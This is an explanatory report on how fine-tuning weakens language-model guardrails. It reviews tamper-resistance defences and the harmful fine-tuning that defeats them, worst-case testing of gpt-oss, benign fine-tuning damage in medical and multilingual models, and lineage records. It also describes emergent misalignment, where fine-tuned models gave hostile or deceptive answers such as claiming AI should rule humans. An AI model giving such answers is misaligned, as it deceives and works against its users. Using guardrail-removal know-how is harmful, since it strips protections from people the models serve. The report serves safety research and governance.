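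These checks won't apply to many new OpenAI models, because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs even from existing customers if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 14 January 2027, it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. An organisation that relies on one of these models will need a replacement by then, and the old model's safety results won't apply to the new one.

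As of March 2025, Microsoft checked both the training data and the fine-tuned model on its Azure service. If the data contained harmful content above a set level of severity, the job failed, and Microsoft sent the customer a list of the categories of harmful content and did not charge for the job. If the job succeeded, Microsoft tested the new model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment.

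Researchers have evaded such checks in published work, so passing them is useful evidence that a model's guardrails hold, but not proof. The checks probably work better against careless customers and unsophisticated attackers. They also work only if the provider controls the training, and nobody controls how an open-weight model is trained after its release.

### Can a model resist the training?

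Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights before release. Tamper resistance is how well trained-in guardrails survive deliberate changes to the weights. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, which gives a defender two strategies. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences and called these strategies anchoring and self-destruction.

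Anchoring is meant to make harmful training ineffective. One such defence, Booster, simulates a small step of harmful training during the developer's safety training and penalises the model according to how much that step helped it learn harmful answers. Another, TAR, simulates a longer attack and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards.

With self-destruction defenses, harmful fine-tuning can succeed, but it should ruin the model in the process. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the model so that after that step it would answer ordinary conversation with only an error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Training this habit away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

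Many defences in both groups have a loss of this form:

L(θ) = L₀(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack. L₀ is the ordinary loss for keeping the model safe and useful, R is a penalty for a bad outcome after the attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. For anchoring, the bad outcome is a model that has learned to give harmful answers. For self-destruction, it is a model that still works well on ordinary tasks.

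The weakness is in θ′, because the developer must set the length of the simulated attack before releasing the model, and the attacker can then continue the real attack for longer. More simulation doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the developer has to stop at some point and the attacker can see the result before starting.

To find out how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model on harmful data at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs, and gave undefended versions the same training. During training, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 requests that were not in the training data and capability on 600 questions from four standard tests.

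All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. The average rise was 0.372, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. The defences made practically no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch as in the undefended model.

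Some defences worked better than others. The 72 rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and the smallest would hardly matter in practice. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout all three runs, but it also made the model less capable. Before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on the capability questions, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version.

In other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also less capable. A Qwen model defended with VAA ended with a harmfulness of 0.241, while its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give. This is close to the intended result of a self-destruction defence, although VAA is an anchoring method. CTRAP, which is designed to cause a collapse, did less well on Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability dropped only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker would have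 kept most of the model's usefulness.

The experiment was limited because the team ran each combination only once, used one harmful dataset, and tested six of the fifteen defences. But the researchers only kept training the models, whereas a skilled opponent might design attacks against particular defences. A longer attack might also have defeated VAA on Zephyr.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by searching for effective attack settings instead of extending one attack. Among the defended models published by other researchers, TAR showed the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the defended model scored about 0.18 on the capability test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Few organisations would accept that loss for a modest gain in safety. The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models,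 and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving capability.

Defences that focus on fine-tuning can leave models open to other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two prominent defences, TAR and a self-destruction method called SEAM, without any fine-tuning.

These defences work better against small attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them to resist a much weaker attack, which used short training on data that was only 2% harmful. Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Such defences could help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but they are not reliable protection against someone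 who wants to remove the guardrails.

Defenders can resist harmful fine-tuning much better when they control the training. Tian and colleagues developed a defence called SafeHold for fine-tuning services. At every step of the customer's training, the provider also trains the model on eight harmful requests that the provider supplies. One part of the loss keeps the probabilities for the first token of the answer close to those of the starting model, and another trains the model to complete the refusal. After training on harmful data, models with SafeHold gave unsafe responses 23% of the time on average, compared with 95% without it and 52% for the starting models.

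More training did not weaken this protection. The rate fell from 36% after one pass through the harmful data to 23% after two, because every additional harmful step came with more safety training. The results were still uneven, and one Mistral model gave unsafe answers to between 32% and 45% of the requests, depending on the test. More importantly, the method works only if whoever runs the training includes it, and a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

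Filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, avoids this weakness because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. Neither Hossain's team nor Zloczower's tested models trained that way, so their results concern the durability of refusals and other behaviors added late in training, and don't show that every form of tamper resistance must fail.

### Measuring the worst case instead

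A developer can also assume that somebody will remove the guardrails and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had often reported how frequently an open model refused unsafe requests. That figure applies to the model as released, and people have since published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

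The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought an attacker might gain most.

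A model reaches High, OpenAI's threshold for concern in biology, if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that threshold. On four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

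A model's refusal to answer is poor evidence that it can't answer. On one of the biology tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it did better than the human experts.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned in pretraining by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This had little visible effect. With its refusals trained away, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the data. This is less encouraging than what O'Brien and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because their filter removed almost everything relevant to a narrow subject, while OpenAI left a lot of biology text in the training data.

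Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not greatly advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison probably overstated the added risk, because the team did not give the rival open models the same harmful training and so did not measure their worst cases.

However, if each developer judges its model only by the risk it adds over the best open model already available, many small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless. The comparison with a fixed danger level is therefore the more important half of OpenAI's test, and it depends more than the other half on whether the company set that level correctly.

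A worst-case test also provides little information about harms that need no rare knowledge, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. A hospital or a bank is much more likely to encounter those failures. The result helps a developer decide whether to publish the weights, but a governance team still has to check whether the guardrails work in the copy it uses.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also dated. When OpenAI ran the test, it was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. It will shut down o3, the main model gpt-oss was compared with, on 11 December 2026. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models have since warned that their systems may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that open-weight models are only several months behind. A new open-weight model would need its own worst-case test, and there is no particular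 reason to expect the same result.

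## How well-meant fine-tuning weakens guardrails

An organisation can also weaken a model's guardrails accidentally by fine-tuning it on harmless examples of its own work. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. In separate tests, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary published collections of instructions and helpful answers. Both models then gave more unsafe answers, although the increase was much smaller than after harmful fine-tuning.

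The same team also trained a model on examples that moderation tools did not flag, but which the researchers had written to make the model more obedient. According to Stanford HAI's brief, between 10 and 100 of these examples were enough to make it answer a wide range of harmful requests. The method was much less effective on three newer models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Safety Offset Learning*. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the models' average scores on one set of harmful requests were between 1.00 and 1.26 after training on the obedience data, close to their scores after training on ordinary data.

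The early results showed that fine-tuning can damage guardrails by accident, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens now or how severe the damage is. Newer studies differ on both.

### A hundred models

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), Khan, Winecoff and colleagues examined the safety of 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the team compared with the originals. Benign fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, but in no consistent direction. Models frequently improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

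Safety tests can give conflicting results for the same model because they measure different behaviours. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on cautious letters to clients, the model might become more careful about giving legal advice but also more willing to explain how to forge a signature. The tests would then correctly show an improvement on legal advice and damage on criminal requests.

Khan and colleagues object to the common practice of assessing only the original model and assuming that its safety carries over to fine-tuned versions. Their results support this objection, but they don't show that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe.

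### Medical models and their originals

Developers have published many medical versions of the same few open models, which makes medicine a good field for comparisons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put together 1,100 dangerous medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug interactions. They phrased the requests as a clinician, student or technician plausibly might, and used GPT-5 as the judge model. These are some of the unsafe response rates they found:

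| General model | Medical version | General model's rate | Medical version's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aloe Beta | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Aloe Beta | 20.7% | 22.6% |

The general Llama model gave about 18 unsafe answers, and UltraMedical gave about 673. Most of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained harmful guidance concrete enough to use. Such answers made up 47.5% of all its answers, compared with 1.5% for the general model. Medical-Finetuned gave only about 53 unsafe answers, about three times as many as the general model but far fewer than UltraMedical. The description "medical fine-tuning" is therefore too broad to help a buyer much in judging safety.

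Li and colleagues tested finished medical models and did not do the medical training themselves. Developers can build such models from the safety-trained version of Llama or from the base version, which never had guardrails. The buyer gets an unsafe model either way, but only models built from the safety-trained version provide evidence about whether medical training accidentally weakens guardrails.

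*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found the opposite result for the same family of medical models. The study gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed, to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the 14 medical models, including the UltraMedical ones, were safer than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models were safer by 3.4 percentage points, which is well within what chance would produce.

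The two results for UltraMedical can both be correct. In the robot test, the 17 Llama models broke principles of medical ethics in 80.7% of cases on average, so the general versions had few guardrails for fine-tuning to weaken. On the written requests, the general Llama model was almost perfectly safe and could only get worse. The Aloe and OpenBioLLM models did worse than their general counterparts in the robot test, and their unsafe response rates in Li's test were also high, at 61.8% for OpenBioLLM.

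*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Japanese with conversations that built up to an unethical request over three messages. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 to 10, where higher was safer. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, the medical model built from it, scored 4.50. At 32 billion weights, the general model scored 6.40 and the medical one 4.85. The larger model started out safer but its score fell further, so its size did not prevent the decline. The medical models' weakness also appeared in English.

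Comparisons between published models can't isolate the effect of training, because their makers may have changed several things at once. To avoid this problem, *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 96.0% to 81.5% on another. It began to answer questions about making illegal drugs, which have little to do with ordinary consultations. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a team that checked only medical performance would have missed the damage.

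The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real customer support exchanges from a booking service. Before training, the models strongly refused 42.6% of harmful requests on average. Afterwards, the share fell to single digits. The damage was worst when the researchers left customers' personal details in the training data, so companies have a safety reason as well as good legal reasons to remove them.

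Medical fine-tuning can also cause failures unrelated to refusal. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models clinical cases in which the patient contradicted the evidence, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to alcohol. Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3% of the judgements it had got right without the contradiction. A medically fine-tuned version abandoned 50.0% (14 of 28). Testing the models with harmful requests would not reveal this failure, because nobody in these cases asks for anything harmful.

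### The language of training and testing

Many organisations fine-tune a model to work better in their own language. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues took 1,000 harmless English examples, checked them by hand for anything related to safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language version. Counting repeats and variations, they tested more than 350 models on 440 harmful requests.

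These are the unsafe response rates of the smallest model in each family, all tested in English:

| Model | Before training | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The examples had nearly the same content in every language, but their effects were quite different. Qwen seemed to become safer, but probably didn't. It also answered fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that the training made it worse at answering requests of any kind.

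The researchers also translated the harmful requests and tested each model in the language it was trained in. After training in Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B became less safe in English but safer in Hindi. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 34.5% to 50.5% on the English requests and fell from 23.0% to 13.7% on the Hindi ones.

The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, generally changed less. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A reassuring English test could have misled an organisation serving Portuguese speakers into putting that model into use.

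Hawkins and colleagues used rather forceful training settings, so some of their figures may be higher than a cautious supplier would see. With gentler settings, training in English still raised Gemma-3-1B's rate on the English requests from 30.2% to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% under the original settings.

### Models that came through unharmed

Fine-tuning did little lasting damage in other experiments. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets, using four adapter settings for each pairing of model and dataset. Only the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, gave harmful answers more often on average at the end than at the start. The two models with 8 billion weights finished about as safe as they had started. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model started with a high rate of harmful answers, which had fallen by the end.

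The damage was usually greatest early in training, but a supplier would probably choose a final version, since these were generally the best at the task. Some of the early damage may not have been real, because the judge model often labelled meaningless answers as unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data did little damage to guardrails. They trained three models on harmless general instructions, then sent them harmful requests from three collections. On the collection with the most direct requests, the models' average scores were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, where 1 is a clear refusal.

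These results deserve as much weight as the alarming ones, and any explanation of accidental damage has to cover why it often doesn't happen. They come from direct experiments on fairly recent models, and one of the datasets was broadly similar to those that did damage in 2023. But the Canadian team trained mostly on school maths, science questions and reading comprehension, which are very different from a clinic's correspondence.

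### Why harmless training can do harm

Forgetting is the obvious explanation for why well-meant fine-tuning weakens guardrails. Fine-tuning changes weights that safety training had set, and nothing in the usual loss preserves what those weights did before. If forgetting were the only cause, a model should gradually become less able to recognize what is harmful, and more fine-tuning should weaken its guardrails further.

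Neither prediction fits the evidence well. *DataShield* (2026) measured a model's internal signals for harmfulness and compliance before and after benign fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable, and the harmfulness signal became somewhat stronger, but so did the tendency to comply. Zhao and colleagues had found much the same in models trained on harmful data. More training also doesn't consistently cause more damage. In the Canadian experiments, further training often reversed the damage, and Hawkins and colleagues saw the largest effects after one pass through the data, not three.

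Another explanation is that ordinary training happens to move the weights in an unsafe direction. To see whether two kinds of training push the weights the same way, researchers can treat each set of changes as a long list of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists of changes, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means both kinds of training make changes in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

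Wang and colleagues measured how similar the weight changes from harmless training were to those from training on two harmful datasets. The similarities were 0.11 and 0.29 for ordinary harmless data, which barely affected safety in their experiments, and only slightly higher, at 0.14 and 0.30, for specially altered harmless data, which weakened the guardrails considerably. The difference was clearer for one of the harmful datasets when the team looked only at the 5% of entries where the two kinds of harmless training differed most (0.04 for ordinary data against 0.13 for altered data). So there may be an unsafe direction, but it accounts for a small part of what fine-tuning does to the weights, and the overall direction of the change is a poor guide to safety.

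The size of the change isn't much more informative. For each model, Hawkins and colleagues calculated how the average activations for harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones, and then how far training had moved that difference:

Δv = v(after) − v(before)

In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest movement, yet the models trained in English often stayed closest to their original behaviour. In both Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest increases in unsafe answers, while in the larger Gemma and Qwen models, small movements came with more refusals. A supplier who reports that fine-tuning "changed the model very little" may be right about the size of the change, but that doesn't show whether the guardrails still work.

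Researchers have also looked for the cause in the training data. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson searched a harmless dataset for the examples that a model processed most like harmful ones. Training on those examples weakened the guardrails more than training on a random selection. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, using 100 examples chosen this way. The scores were worse than after ordinary training in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a small margin and at most by 0.55 points on the five-point scale.

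Similarity to harmful data therefore seems to matter somewhat. But it can't easily explain the effect of language, because Hawkins and colleagues got very different results with translations of the same examples. The type of task may matter too. *Multitask-Bench* found that translation and code generation did more damage than summarisation and classification. None of these tasks is harmful, and it is hard to see why translation should resemble harmful data more than summarisation does.

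### Learning to answer instead of refuse

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests because they look dangerous. If the fine-tuning data pairs such requests with good answers, the model learns to answer where it used to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the same thing using harmful requests. The model may learn to answer only the harmless requests, or it may learn to refuse less in general.

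Training makes the largest updates for tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, and a model that would refuse a request gives a low probability to the start of a helpful answer. A few training examples that answer such requests can therefore change the model more than a larger number of examples with requests it would have answered anyway.

To test the idea, the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on harmless requests that it tended to refuse. They ran two versions of the experiment, with identical training answers and almost the same initial refusal rates, 91% and 94%. They then sent each trained model 520 harmful requests. The share of answers that contained no refusal phrase was 69% in the first version and 5% in the second.

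The versions differed in how easily the model could find a shortcut. In the second, the requests shared a superficial, predictable feature, so the model could learn to disregard that feature without changing its other refusals. The first version had no such pattern, and the model apparently became less inclined to refuse in general. A third version also had no shortcut, but the model initially refused only 33% of the requests, and the share was 0.11. Serious damage seems to require both that many refusals are overturned and that the model has no easy way to treat them as exceptions.

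The team ran each version only once, and an answer without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. But the gap between 0.69 and 0.05 is too wide to be explained by small chance differences in training, and a separate experiment supports the mechanism. The researchers rewrote the same 100 harmless requests in four ways and kept the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its answers to harmful requests received average scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 from a judge model, in the same order. Training on the original requests gave a score of 1.00.

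This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others. It fits the finding that damaged models still recognise harm, since the training changes only how they respond to it. It also explains why training on school maths is usually safe, because models rarely refuse maths questions and so have few refusals to unlearn. It may also explain why damage can fade. Where a shortcut was available, Wang and colleagues sometimes saw harmful answers increase early in training and then largely disappear, possibly because the model first learned to refuse less and later learned the narrower rule. Any claim that this happened in the Canadian experiments would be a guess.

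It might also explain some of the medical results. A poisons information service, for example, would have an archive full of questions about lethal doses, asked for good reasons and properly answered. Before fine-tuning, a cautious model would refuse many of them. The same could be true of a police force or a computer security company. But neither Li's team nor *SafeTune* checked how many of the training questions the starting models would have refused, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

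The explanation is incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues had removed anything related to safety from their examples, so the models presumably refused few of them, yet Gemma-3-1B's unsafe response rate still more than doubled. Wang and colleagues also made their most damaging data on purpose. When only a tenth of the training examples were of that kind, the model answered 11% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 94% when all the examples were. An ordinary company's data would probably be closer to the one-tenth mix.

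### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave maliciously when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. Keegan's *Feeding insecure code into an AI model* reported on an answer that proposed a dinner party made up of Nazis. On a small set of questions chosen to bring out this behaviour, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20% of the time.

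The name refers to this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour. It seems to have happened because the answers quietly harmed someone who had asked for help. Flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. When the training requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class, the models learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere.

Later work reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found patterns in a model's activations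 that corresponded to something like a malicious character, and could increase or reduce the behaviour by adjusting them. They suggest that the model learns to answer as the sort of character who would give the bad advice in the training data. This could be easier to learn than a long list of separate mistakes for a model already trained on a great deal of fiction and internet argument.

Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals. Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models answered harmful requests much more readily, but they seldom said anything malicious in answer to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models still refused many harmful requests, but could respond maliciously to a user who wanted help with something innocent. A low unsafe response rate on a list of harmful requests therefore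 can't rule out emergent misalignment, and a tester has to ask ordinary open-ended questions too.

The danger is probably small for an organisation with decent training data. The researchers used datasets of consistently bad answers, unlike an archive with a few outdated letters. The risk is more realistic when a supplier trains on large amounts of unchecked material, such as public forum advice or unreviewed code. Wrong answers in that material are a safety problem as well as a quality problem, even if a content filter wouldn't flag any of them.

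### What predicts damage

Training data with no harmful content can still weaken a model's guardrails. Wang and colleagues ran their datasets through a filter model, which flagged none of the examples that did the most damage and 0.6% of the ordinary ones that did almost no damage. Checking for harmful examples is still worthwhile because they do much more damage than harmless ones, but a clean result rules out only this worst case.

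Good performance on the task a model was fine-tuned for is also not evidence that it is still safe. The medical model in *SafeTune* kept its knowledge but lost a third of its refusals. Across the six models Hawkins and colleagues trained, general ability and unsafe answers sometimes rose together and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

Small models seem to be more fragile. In the nine-language study, the models with about 1 billion weights changed the most, and in the Canadian experiments, the only model that got worse on average was also that size. However, the loss in *JMedEthicBench* was greater at 32 billion weights than at 8 billion, so size alone does not make a larger model a safe choice. Hardly any of this research covers the big closed models that companies fine-tune through a provider's service.

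The subject of the fine-tuning data partly predicts whether it will weaken a model's guardrails. Training on translation, code, and conversations with patients or customers has weakened them in at least one study each, while training on school maths and science questions has mostly been harmless. But the medical versions of one Llama model ranged from 4.8% to 61.2% on the same test, so the subject alone is not a reliable guide.

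The most promising warning sign is the number of training questions the starting model refuses, which a supplier can count before training. If the model refuses many, the training will teach it to answer questions it used to decline, so there is good reason to expect damage. But the count predicts damage poorly. Across nine versions of Wang's experiment, the correlation between initial refusals and later damage was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, because shortcuts often kept the damage small. The researchers know of no way to measure in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut. A low count doesn't show that the data is safe either, since the carefully checked examples still damaged Gemma-3-1B.

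## Recording which model is in use and who can change it

None of these warning signs predicts damage well enough to replace a test, and a test result applies only to the weights that the testers used. A review therefore starts by establishing exactly which model the organisation has. The governance team can do this with a lineage record, which is a short list of where the model came from, what anyone has done to it since, and who can change it. Compiling it takes no machine-learning skill, but the supplier has to provide most of the answers.

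### What goes into the record

The first entry is the starting model and its exact version. A family name such as "Llama" is not enough, because developers often publish a base model and a safety-trained model under names that differ by one word. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the base and safety-trained versions of a small Llama model. On a 100-point scale, the base version scored 17.5 points lower on general safety tests and 34.5 points lower on tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks. The record should also show where the supplier got its copy, since a copy uploaded by someone else may differ from the developer's.

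The record then lists every later training run, with its date, the data used and who carried it out. If a run produced an adapter, the supplier should state whether the adapter is still a separate file or has been merged into the main weights. If a server switches between adapters, the record needs an entry for each one.

Suppliers sometimes combine models without any further training. In a merge, software mixes the weights of two or more models that have the same structure. For two models, the simplest version is:

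W = (1 − α) × W₁ + α × W₂

W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding matrices in the two parent models, and α is the second parent's share. If a weight is 0.20 in the first parent and 0.40 in the second, and α is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.26. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that all the mainstream merging methods work roughly this way. The supplier should list every parent, including the minor ones, because any of them could have lost its guardrails before the merge.

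Compression, which engineers usually call quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes many of the weights, so a safety result for the full-size model doesn't automatically apply to the compressed one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classes a compressed model as derived from the original, as it does a model made by further training or merging the original's weights.

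Popular models have many such descendants. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi counted 845 fine-tuned versions, 617 adapters, 230 compressed copies and 25 merges of one small Llama model on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts nearly three million models.

The record should also cover guardrails outside the model's weights. For each external filter, the team should write down its version, whether it checks requests or answers, and whether it was on when the supplier tested the product. The system prompt needs a version number and a date, because someone can change it in a minute without changing the model's files.

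The last technical entry is a file fingerprint, or hash, a short string of letters and digits that software calculates from a file's entire contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one weight changes it, so matching hashes show that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

Large models often come as several files, and each file needs its own fingerprint, as does any separate adapter. IT departments should be familiar with this kind of request because, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), this year's update to the minimum contents of an ordinary software inventory added a fingerprint for each component. Organisations that use a model through a provider's interface have no file to check. They have to record the provider's exact version name and the date, and rely on the provider not to change the model behind that name.

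A matching fingerprint shows that two files are the same, but not that the model is safe. It can also help establish where a model came from. If the developer publishes fingerprints for its official release and the supplier kept its original download, anyone can compare that download's fingerprint with the published one. The comparison has to use the original download because fine-tuning changes the file, and therefore its fingerprint.

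Beside each entry, the team should write who can change that part of the product. For example, if the supplier's software downloads the current version of a model from a public page whenever it restarts, the owner of that page can change the assistant without access to the organisation's systems. The supplier can prevent this by setting the software to use one fixed version. A supplier with remote access may also be able to replace an adapter or turn off a filter, so the record should show whom the supplier must tell before making such a change.

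### What published documents leave out

Much of this information should be in the model card, the description that developers publish alongside a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

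The figure for safety fields is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety keywords, and their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers included every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" could have matched. Cards that did discuss safety often had only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

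Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often a model was downloaded and how much safety language its model card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

The fine-tuned models that suppliers are likely to build on or sell have less documentation. Han and Takahashi collected 3,353 fine-tuned versions and adapters of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They filtered the model cards by keyword and used a language model to check the rest. They found that 815 cards (24%) documented the training data, 324 (10%) documented anything about safety, and 213 covered the task, the training method, the data and safety. The language model was small and may have misclassified some cards, but only very large errors would change the conclusion that most cards lack this information.

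Even a card that mentions safety can mislead. Han and Takahashi counted a card as documenting safety even if it only announced that the model's refusals had been removed. They also tested some of the smaller models, including one whose card described training on a content-safety dataset. It scored 14.2 points lower on safety than the official safety-trained version, while a model whose card said it no longer refused scored only 1.9 points lower. Every model was given a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have raised the second model's score. Still, a reader of the two cards would almost certainly have picked the wrong model as safer.

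The parent model is often unrecorded too. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how uploaders can name the model behind a fine-tuned version, an adapter or a compressed copy, and list several parents for a merge. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

Some organisations ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials instead. This lists a system's models, data, licences and other components in a fixed format that software can read. A model card, by contrast, is mostly prose about behaviour and intended use. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a standard tool to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out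 of 100, and no model scored above 69.

Every inventory had all the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number and a version, but the part covering training data, limitations and safety was only 19.5% complete on average. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, though only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. Some of the gaps come from the tool, because two of the fields it scores were empty for every model. Even so, a supplier could hand over an inventory that passes an automatic format check but gives the team very little information about the model.

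### Safety cards and inventories

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card to fill these gaps for open-weight models. The card records the exact base model, any merging, and any other models that influenced this one without contributing weights, for example by writing its training examples. A table lists each stage of safety training and whether people or another AI system judged the answers. The developer also reports how the model responded to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play and gradually escalating conversations, along with the number of test requests, who or what judged the responses, and the date.

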